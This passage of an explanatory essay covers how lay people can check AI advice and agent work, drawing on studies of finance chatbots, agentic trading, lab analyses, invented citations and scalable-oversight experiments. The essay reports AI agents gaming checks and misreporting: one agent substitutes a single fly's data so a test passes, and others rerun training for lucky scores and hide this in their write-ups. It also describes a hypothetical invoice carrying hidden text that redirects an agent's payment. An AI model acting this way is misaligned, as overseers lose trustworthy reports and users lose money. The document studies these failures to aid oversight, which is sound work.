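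The second study is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots. It assigned 721 people to one of four tasks: have the persuasive conversation, talk with an AI told only to engage with the belief, write down their own reasons, or define unrelated financial terms. The persuasive conversation lowered belief by about 49 points compared with the unrelated task. Talking with the AI told only to engage made no significant difference on average, but 27.6% of the people who did so moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those given the unrelated task.

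One explanation is that GPT-4o was inconsistent. When the researchers asked it to rate the misconceptions several times, it sometimes agreed with the misconceptions. But the instructions were not the only difference between the groups. Only the persuasive group had a conversation of several turns, and the researchers excluded people who sent too few relevant messages only from that group. Some of the advantage may therefore come from longer discussion and more engaged participants. All three studies also measured stated beliefs, not what people did with their money.

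A user could ask a chatbot for the best case against her own view before she asks how to act on it. That would give an ordinary model an instruction similar to the persuasive one, though the studies didn't test whether users can produce the effect themselves. She would also need some idea of which of her beliefs to challenge.

### Sounding like a financial planner

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, examined what makes financial advice seem reliable. They wrote advice for eight decisions, such as paying off a credit card or holding too much of one company's stock, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. All three versions gave the same recommendation and the same main reasons. The 285 American participants saw the advice with a correct source label, a wrong one or none.

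Participants found the planner's style clearer and more applicable than the AI's, and worried less that it would cause harm. When they compared all three versions, 47.4% ranked the planner's style first, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI's. The preference was just as strong without labels. A label naming an expert mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable.

The recommendations were equally good, so the study can't show whether people would have spotted bad advice. It also measured only what people said they would trust. It does show that a professional manner raises confidence even when the recommendation is no better. An AI can adopt that manner on request, so savers can't treat it as evidence that the advice is good.

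Some savers also believe they have protections that they don't. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 in July 2026 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output. Most understood that AI can be inaccurate (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%). But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if the advice failed.

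The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though it would probably regulate a tool set up specifically to give financial advice. The FCA advises users to ask an AI for its sources and check them. This is sensible, but it would not have helped the saver with the unused tax wrapper, because the agent's facts were correct.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much people lose by following AI advice. Live Science cites a 2025 survey by Pearl.com in which 19% of 2,000 American adults reported losing more than $100 that way. Pearl sells access to professionals, so it benefits from such a finding, and the figure leaves out gains and unnoticed losses.

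### When the agent can move the money

An agent with access to an account can lose money before its user has read anything. In May, the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have since opened accounts for these agents, with more than $1.6 billion in trades. Agents could buy only shares at first but can now also trade options and cryptocurrency.

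The most useful safeguard for a lay user is a separate account, which limits the agent to the money she deposits there. She doesn't need to understand investing to set that limit, and an agent that only buys shares can't lose more than she put in. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, though, the agent can read data from all her Robinhood accounts. She can review trades beforehand or let the agent trade without her approval. For card purchases, eWeek's *Robinhood Now Lets AI Agents Trade Stocks, Spend Money* describes spending limits and optional manual approval.

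Limits and confirmations work best against errors that anyone can recognise. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A cap would have stopped that payment, and anyone checking the amount would have seen the mistake. Neither helps much when an agent orders the right number of shares in an unsuitable company. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that agents' strategies can be hard to monitor or stop in real time. The broker does not guarantee that an agent's output is suitable, and the customer remains responsible for the trades.

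*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports researchers' argument that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses her money through an error. That may be true of a bad trade, but some payments have more protection. In the United States, Regulation E limits people's liability for unauthorised or incorrect transfers from bank accounts if they alert the bank promptly (Bessette and Clarke, *What Is Regulation E and How Does It Impact Your Bank Account?*). It is unclear whether a payment counts as unauthorised when the customer gave the agent access.

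*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, finds the same problem with credit cards. The law treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had even apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. A cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

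British rules leave a similar gap. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary* describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays him. The bank could refuse to refund the payment as unauthorised, because the owner had authorised the agent to settle invoices. A separate scheme covers payments made when a fraudster deceives "a consumer", but the rules don't make clear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

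Much may therefore depend on exactly what the user allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A user can prevent some losses by permitting payments only to named suppliers, using verified bank details, up to a fixed amount. If she keeps a copy of that instruction, she can show it to the bank when the agent goes beyond it.

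## How do errors go unnoticed when AI agents do scientific work?

Science has safeguards that a saver's pension plan lacks. Researchers write down their methods, other experts review their papers, and anyone with the equipment can repeat an experiment. Trained scientists have still missed errors made by AI agents. In one case, they missed the error because the agent's answer was correct.

### One fly in place of the group

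Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing whether agents could carry out ordinary analyses. In one task, the agent had to compare the forward speeds of fruit flies with a small light on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame of a video. The laboratory's rule was to average each fly's speeds first and then average across the flies.

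The agent skipped the first step and used one fly with plenty of labelled data to represent the whole group. It passed because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose four flies have these average speeds, in millimetres per second:

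| Fly | Light off | Light on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| Average | 10 | 16.25 | 6.25 |

Suppose also that the test accepts any change within 0.5 of the correct 6.25. An agent that uses only fly A reports 6 and passes, but it would have failed if it had used the same method with any of the other three flies. One passing result is therefore weak evidence that the method was sound.

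Copying one fly's data also hides how much the flies differ. In the table, the change ranges from 1 to 11. With only four flies, the 95% margin of error puts the average change between about −0.3 and 12.8, so the light may have had no effect. If the agent fills all four rows with fly A's data, every change is 6 and the effect looks perfectly consistent. Someone who sees only the average can't tell how uncertain the result is.

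A lay user could have caught this shortcut by asking for each fly's averages and noticing that the rows were identical or missing, but only if she knew that the analysis should include those averages. The laboratory was testing the agent, so it already had the correct answer to compare with, which someone using an agent for new research would not have.

### An error of one frame

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). This meant calculating the leg tip's speed from its position, smoothing out the noise and applying a cutoff.

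An AI agent can put labels on the wrong frames when it moves data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so frame 99 in Python is frame 100 in MATLAB. If the agent doesn't adjust for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plots look plausible.

How much the error matters depends on what the scientist is measuring. In another invented example, a leg repeatedly swings for five frames and then stands for five. Shifting the labels by one frame mislabels two frames in every ten, but five of the ten are still labeled as swing, so the total swing time would be correct. The recorded time of each lift would be off by one frame.

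Ryo quickly checked this kind of analysis by plotting the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. A supervisor who knows how flies walk can do this check in seconds. She also has to know that the labels are meaningless when the fly is standing still or grooming, so the agent must match the leg data to a separate record of when the fly was walking. Passi and Singh list knowledge as one of four conditions for effective oversight, and a supervisor without it couldn't use the plot to spot an error.

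Even Ryo's plot can fail to show the indexing error, because the lines still alternate if everything shifts by one frame. Someone could catch it by finding a few moments in the video when a leg visibly leaves the ground and checking whether the label changes on the same frame. A patient lay user could do that if a scientist had told her to. Experts who can't review every analysis could at least write down such checks for the people who run them.

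### Invented references that passed expert review

Looking up a cited paper takes no scientific training, yet reviewers have let through many citations to papers that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. They estimate that papers in these four collections contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

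Their software searched for each reference's title in an index built from two large academic databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, and the software searched again. It then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references. Those that still had no match weren't necessarily invented by an AI, since authors have always made mistakes and databases have gaps. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess.

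By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences, law and the humanities. This method can't identify which references are fake, and it is accurate only if ordinary errors stayed about as common as before. AI is still the most likely cause of the rise, because the excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with those signs.

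The estimate is probably low. The search allowed for spelling and formatting mistakes, and it counted a reference as real if the title existed, even if the authors or journal were wrong. It also counted a title as real if several papers had cited it, which could include an invented reference that enough authors had copied. The four collections also hold only part of the scientific literature. Part of the total is projected, though, because the data ended in August 2025 and the researchers assumed that the trends continued to December.

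Most of these references were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. The share of papers with a few unmatched references grew much faster than the share in which at least half were unmatched. This makes spot checks unreliable. The papers in the audit averaged about 44 references. If one of the 44 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has an 11% chance of finding it.

Reviewers can't detect invented references just by reading them, according to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), because an invented reference may combine the names of real researchers with a real conference and a believable date. The researchers examined 353 papers that four computing conferences published in 2025, and found 38 references in 13 of them whose titles did not exist at the cited location. Some were reworded titles of real papers, while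 others resembled nothing the researchers could find. The same conferences' 2021 papers contained no such references. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for citations.

Checking a full reference list is tedious but manageable. Software by Bienz and colleagues left about five to ten references per paper for a person to look up. But reviewers, unlike opposing lawyers, gain little from exposing an invented source. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server, screen submissions but don't systematically check references, and about 79% of the invented ones passed screening.

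Inexperienced researchers also seem more likely to miss invented references. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Someone who knows a field well is more likely to question a reference she doesn't recognize.

Invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that seem to exist only as references in other papers. Bienz and colleagues found one cited title on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The paper had empty figures and was uploaded on the day of the submission deadline for the paper that cited it. A lay user should therefore open the cited work, since a search result may only show that someone else cited it.

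Bienz and colleagues expect completely invented references to disappear as models improve, and they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown in invented references, but their data end before much better models appeared. Better models may do less to prevent citations of real papers for claims those papers don't contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common, and say that reliable ways to detect it are still being developed.

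### What novices add to the AI's answer

A scientist who misses an error could usually have found it with more time. Two studies of people with little biology experience show what happens when the supervisor also lacks the knowledge to find errors.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard problems to solve on a computer, in some cases for as long as 13 hours. Some could use several AI models, while others had only the internet. The study describes those with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI.

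The AI often did even better on its own. On one set of questions it scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. On another, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The study resembled sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a more capable AI and researchers score the results against known answers. On both sets of questions the novices failed the deference test, because they would have scored higher by submitting the AI's answers unchanged.

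Among the novices with AI, 83.1% tried to verify what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, which suggests that many of the novices' corrections made their work worse. Novices with AI who reported complete confidence were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without AI.

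Novices with AI did outscore the best model alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with the AI was especially useful on this test. However, a few participants had found questions from it online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is weak evidence that the novices' judgement helped. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, which also makes the exact scores uncertain.

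Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices' scores measure how much the AI could help them produce answers, but a novice who submits an expert-level answer may still be unable to explain why it is right.

Work in a physical laboratory was harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet but had no scientist to guide them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

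The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did not finish more often, but they tended to get further through the steps.

Their work records suggest that supervising the AI was part of the difficulty. On one task, the AI models often recommended the wrong materials. The group with AI first requested materials sooner than the group without it, but its requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to think of the right follow-up question.

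Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. One possible reason is that laboratory work gives feedback that a written answer does not. A novice can see that an experiment has failed, though she may not know whether the AI's advice or her own technique caused the failure.

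### When the agent writes up its own results

Users who can't follow an analysis may rely on the agent's summary of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the summary would have misled such users. The research group Epoch AI asked two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models, and gave each up to 3,000 hours of processor time. Researchers had recently published such a method, but neither model had seen it.

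After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain. Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up, but its method achieved none. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a lucky score.

Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and luck typically moves each run about one point up or down. If an agent does 20 runs and reports only the best, it will report about 51.9 on average, an apparent improvement that comes entirely from luck. A reader who knows about the other 19 runs can discount the improvement. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

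The write-ups also described each method's mechanism at length, even though it did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a check of each sentence might have found nothing wrong. The evidence was in the transcripts, where Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A lay user who didn't understand the method could still ask the agent how many runs it had done and compare its answer with the log.

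Agents can also report their data honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, plus processor time for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

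The two agents concluded too much from weak tests. One was supposed to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented data in its final paper, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support.

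An AI reviewer that the agent consulted made the same objection. The AI reviews included many of the faults that human experts later raised, but mixed them with numerous minor complaints. The agent gave them all similar weight and responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both agents' final reports also prominently featured a favourable review from the most lenient AI reviewing tool, although the other tools had been much more critical. A user who relies on AI reviews should therefore ask to see all of them, though she may still struggle to tell a fatal objection from a trivial one.

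The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, so it can't show how often agents overreach. It also doesn't explain why these agents were more candid than Epoch AI's. They ran on a different model, and they were writing papers on open questions, so they had no single score to improve by luck.

Automatic checkers are getting better at finding errors like these. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on policy research with known errors in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Early reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By July 2026, the best checker found 99% in tests with a single error each. Such checkers could give lay users a review they would otherwise never get. But the 99% figure does not count false alarms, and a user who receives ten objections to an analysis still has to decide which ones matter.

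### What a computer-checked proof can settle

Mathematics allows a much firmer check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. An agent can't pass by reaching a true conclusion through faulty reasoning, as it could with the fly. Someone who doesn't understand any of the proof can still trust that the theorem follows, as long as she runs the check herself or gets the result from someone other than the agent.

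However, the kernel checks only the theorem as written, which may not be what anyone meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. An agent can make a theorem true in the same empty way by adding one condition too many. Definitions can also mislead. Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0 there, and a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it would on paper.

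Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. A lay user can help check whether the Lean file contains a placeholder for a missing step, or an extra assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove. A single command lists the assumptions the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, so the user can ask an expert about any others.

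Programmers can use the same technique to prove that software meets a specification. If the specification for the fly analysis had required an average for each fly before the group average, a program that copied one fly's data would have failed, because the two calculations give different answers for most data. But someone who knew the laboratory's rule would have had to write it into the specification. Someone would also have to look at the video, because a proof could not establish whether the tracking software had measured the flies correctly or whether the first row of a file was frame 0 or frame 1.

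## Can non-experts judge answers beyond their knowledge by questioning the AI?

A lay user can check a proof with a proof checker, without relying on the AI, but most legal, financial and scientific answers have no equivalent. She can still question the AI by asking it to explain its reasoning, define its terms or answer the same question again in a new chat, and then decide whether she believes its answer.

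Most of the experiments on this question come from research into scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The problem matters to AI developers because they train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and those judgments stop being useful when people can't tell a good answer from one that is merely persuasive. A lay user already has the same problem whenever an AI is better at tax law than she is.

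### Sandwiching the AI between two groups of people

An experiment on oversight needs someone who can tell which answers are right, and nobody could do that if the AI knew more than everyone. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising oversight on tasks at which the AI is better than some people but worse than others. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between those of the two groups.

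The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but doesn't use it reliably. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from it, and experts step in only at the end to judge how well the non-experts did. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on a great deal of medical text that nevertheless tended to imitate a random internet user. People with no medical training would try to get sound advice from it, and clinicians would score the result.

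Until the scoring, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. When a reader of the proposal insisted that experts be completely absent from training, Cotra agreed. The rule represents a future in which no accountant knows enough to help a taxpayer, though it seems artificial when the taxpayer could phone one. A method that works only because an expert steps in would fail in that future, and the experiment lets researchers identify such methods while experts can still recognise the mistakes.

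One commenter on the proposal compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what she wants but has to explain it to the lawyer, because she doesn't know the law. The commenter argued that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, and that an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract. A lay user has the same difficulty with an agent, since she has to explain what she needs as well as judge what she gets.

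### An early success

Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version of this test in 2022, with a model from the AI company Anthropic that is very weak by today's standards. Two groups of five people answered four-option multiple-choice questions. One group had exam questions from the MMLU collection, many of which require specialised knowledge. The other had questions from the QuALITY collection about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with the model but could not search the web. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they didn't need experts to score the responses.

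| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model beat it by about ten percentage points even when it had the best prompting, so they passed the deference test. These results exclude two people, one from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Both did better than the model, so they did not count as non-experts, but excluding them also made it harder to see whether the model's help could make a capable person do worse.

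The participants said that on the exam questions, they learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it for definitions and background facts before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat in between, so that the model couldn't adjust its reply to fit its earlier ones. Participants also found that the model agreed too readily with their misunderstandings.

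For the stories, one participant found that the most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer. This is a support check, because the story was on the screen and the participant could look for the passage. The exam group could only compare the model's statements with one another and with what they already knew.

Questioning the model also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the participants' pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real user would not. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed a major part of the problem, although accuracy hardly improved during the experiment.

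### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The participants may not have needed to catch the model's errors. A transcript analysis in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

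Recchia and colleagues suggest a simple strategy that could explain part of the success: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how far that could have taken them. Suppose each participant either knew an exam answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they would have had to know about 43% of the answers. If they answered those themselves and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy would have been:

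0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

This figure is almost exactly the 75.4% they achieved, and it assumes that nobody caught an error by questioning the model. The match is partly luck, since people half-know many answers and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard.

The strategy is sensible but becomes less useful as models improve. If a person knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and the model answers a share *a* correctly, she adds *s*(1 − *a*) to the model's accuracy. Someone who knows 43% of the answers adds about 18 percentage points with the 2022 model, but only two with a model that is right 95% of the time. She adds nothing if the model already correctly answers every question she can.

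The transcripts can't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning helped. The pattern did not appear on the stories, which participants had not had time to read, so they had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

### Trained questioners against the AI alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people would know few of the answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer first version of their paper, reports it in full. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers had asked the model, GPT-3.5, the same questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's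 four correctly.

A tutorial taught participants the questioning strategies from the 2022 experiment, including when to reset the chat. They then spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up elsewhere. Their accuracy was 55% before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

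The results are detailed enough to apply the deference test. The model got one of each participant's questions wrong, for a total of 192 errors, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of these (37.5%). Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have kept only about 82% of the model's right answers. They therefore corrected 72 wrong answers but lost about 100 right ones, though some of those losses may have come from participants who finished undecided, which counted as wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, people who lose 18% of its right answers have to correct a little over half of its errors to match its accuracy.

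Even the 72 corrections overstate how well questioning worked. In 20 of these conversations, the model gave the right answer this time and didn't contradict itself. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently picked the right answer by mistake. In the remaining 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. So questioning exposed about 21% of the model's errors. At that rate, participants would have done better than the model alone only if they had changed fewer than 7% of its right answers to wrong ones.

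Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This group generally relied less on the model's preferred answer and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. But those questions were only a quarter of the total, and overall the group got 73% of answers right against 69% for the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The group that didn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone, while the group that read them did not differ significantly from the model.

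The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on a new set of problems. Some participants knew they would earn £6 if this raised the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Nobody reached that target, but imitating one participant, who had held unusually long conversations, raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think this gain came from giving the model more chances to reconsider its answer, not from a new way to detect errors. A lay user may get a better answer by asking an AI to think again without becoming any better at judging it.

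### What a contradiction can tell her

When an AI contradicts itself under questioning, at least one of its statements is wrong, but its original answer may still be right. Suppose that cross-examination produces a contradiction for 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a hundred questions will produce about ten contradictions over wrong answers and seven or eight over right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they will produce about two over wrong answers and nine or ten over right ones, so a user who rejected every answer that led to a contradiction would mostly reject right answers.

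A non-expert can more safely use contradictions to decide what to look up. If an AI gives two different dates for a filing deadline, she should call the court rather than choose the date the AI gives more often. Consistent answers are also weak evidence that the AI is right. Recchia and colleagues point out that questioning won't expose a model that is consistently mistaken or competently deceives its user.

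In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out mathematically when questioning an AI should count as evidence. They build on interactive proofs, a field of computer science in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their model, passing a check counts as evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI said. Clarifying questions don't count, but they can help the user choose a check.

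In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with the fixed records of speakers and rooms. If there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a single check has a one-in-40 chance of finding it, and ten different checks have a 25% chance. The organiser has to choose the requirements herself, because the AI could lead her to ones the schedule meets.

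More checks catch more false claims, but they also make it more likely that a true claim is wrongly rejected. If she wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of sound entries, she has a 55% chance of finding at least one false conflict across all 40, so she should look again before rejecting the schedule. Fatigue makes such mistakes more likely. Splitting a long review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for there being more of them.

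A saver could check a sample of a pension plan's fees in the same way, but not its assumed growth rate, because there are no records to compare it with. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested their ideas only with AI models in both roles, so their results don't show how reliably people would carry out such checks.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. GPT-4 gave an answer and its reasoning for each question, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability that each option was correct before they saw GPT-4's answer, again after they read it, and again after spending about 20 minutes checking it online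 without AI help.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and neither of two groups of participants did better after 20 minutes of searching. The first group was right 74% of the time, and the second, which also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4, was right 73% of the time.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants often treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

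Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no errors. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure of an answer, and her search would find an error 30% of the time if the answer were wrong and never if it were right. When the search finds nothing, she should be about 81% sure. But across all the wrong answers, her average confidence should fall to about 57%, because some searches will find the error. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they gave too much weight to what they found. Their confidence did rise less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that their research helped them somewhat, but not enough, to tell right answers from wrong ones.

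The suggested research questions may have failed partly because they were poor. Where GPT-4 had made errors, legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer, rising to 55% among those it had labelled high priority. The same gap in the model's knowledge can cause both a wrong answer and a poor list of things to check.

Later participants still became more confident in wrong answers, even though they earned $15 for each right answer and could take more than 20 minutes. The guidance made the earlier participants slightly less accurate but did not significantly change the accuracy of the later ones.

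Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had GPT-4's help. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58.3%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this is only a hint that some lay people research better without an answer to confirm. Bowman and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study, in which people and AI did worse together when the AI answered before the person had tried the problem.

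A lay user could therefore spend a few minutes on a question before reading the AI's answer, and write down what she would expect to find if the answer were wrong. Searching for that evidence, and not just for the answer's main claim, would give her a chance of finding it. The experiments did not test this method, and in surgery or evidence law she might not recognise the evidence if she saw it.

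### Fewer errors for lay people to catch

Later experiments with stronger models also suggest that people catch fewer errors as models improve. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people to answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. On mathematics, people who used GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People who used Llama-3.1-8b did no worse than that model alone.

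Chang and colleagues give two reasons. People left out parts of the question or its answer options, so the AI had less information than when it received the full text. People also noticed some of the AI's mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes. The first reason is unrelated to people's ability to judge answers. A lay user can avoid such omissions by pasting in the whole letter or tax form, with private details removed, instead of describing it from memory.

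*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how much lay people could contribute to a newer model, GPT-5-mini. On 952 questions about specialised knowledge, long texts, deception and other subjects, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. Participants were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so knowing exactly when to prefer their answer would have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The researchers could only use the confidence of the model and the participants to choose between answers, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

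On questions where the model had little confidence, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Two other results support this. The biology novices who could consult several AI models also failed the deference test on most comparable questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study of four games, every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

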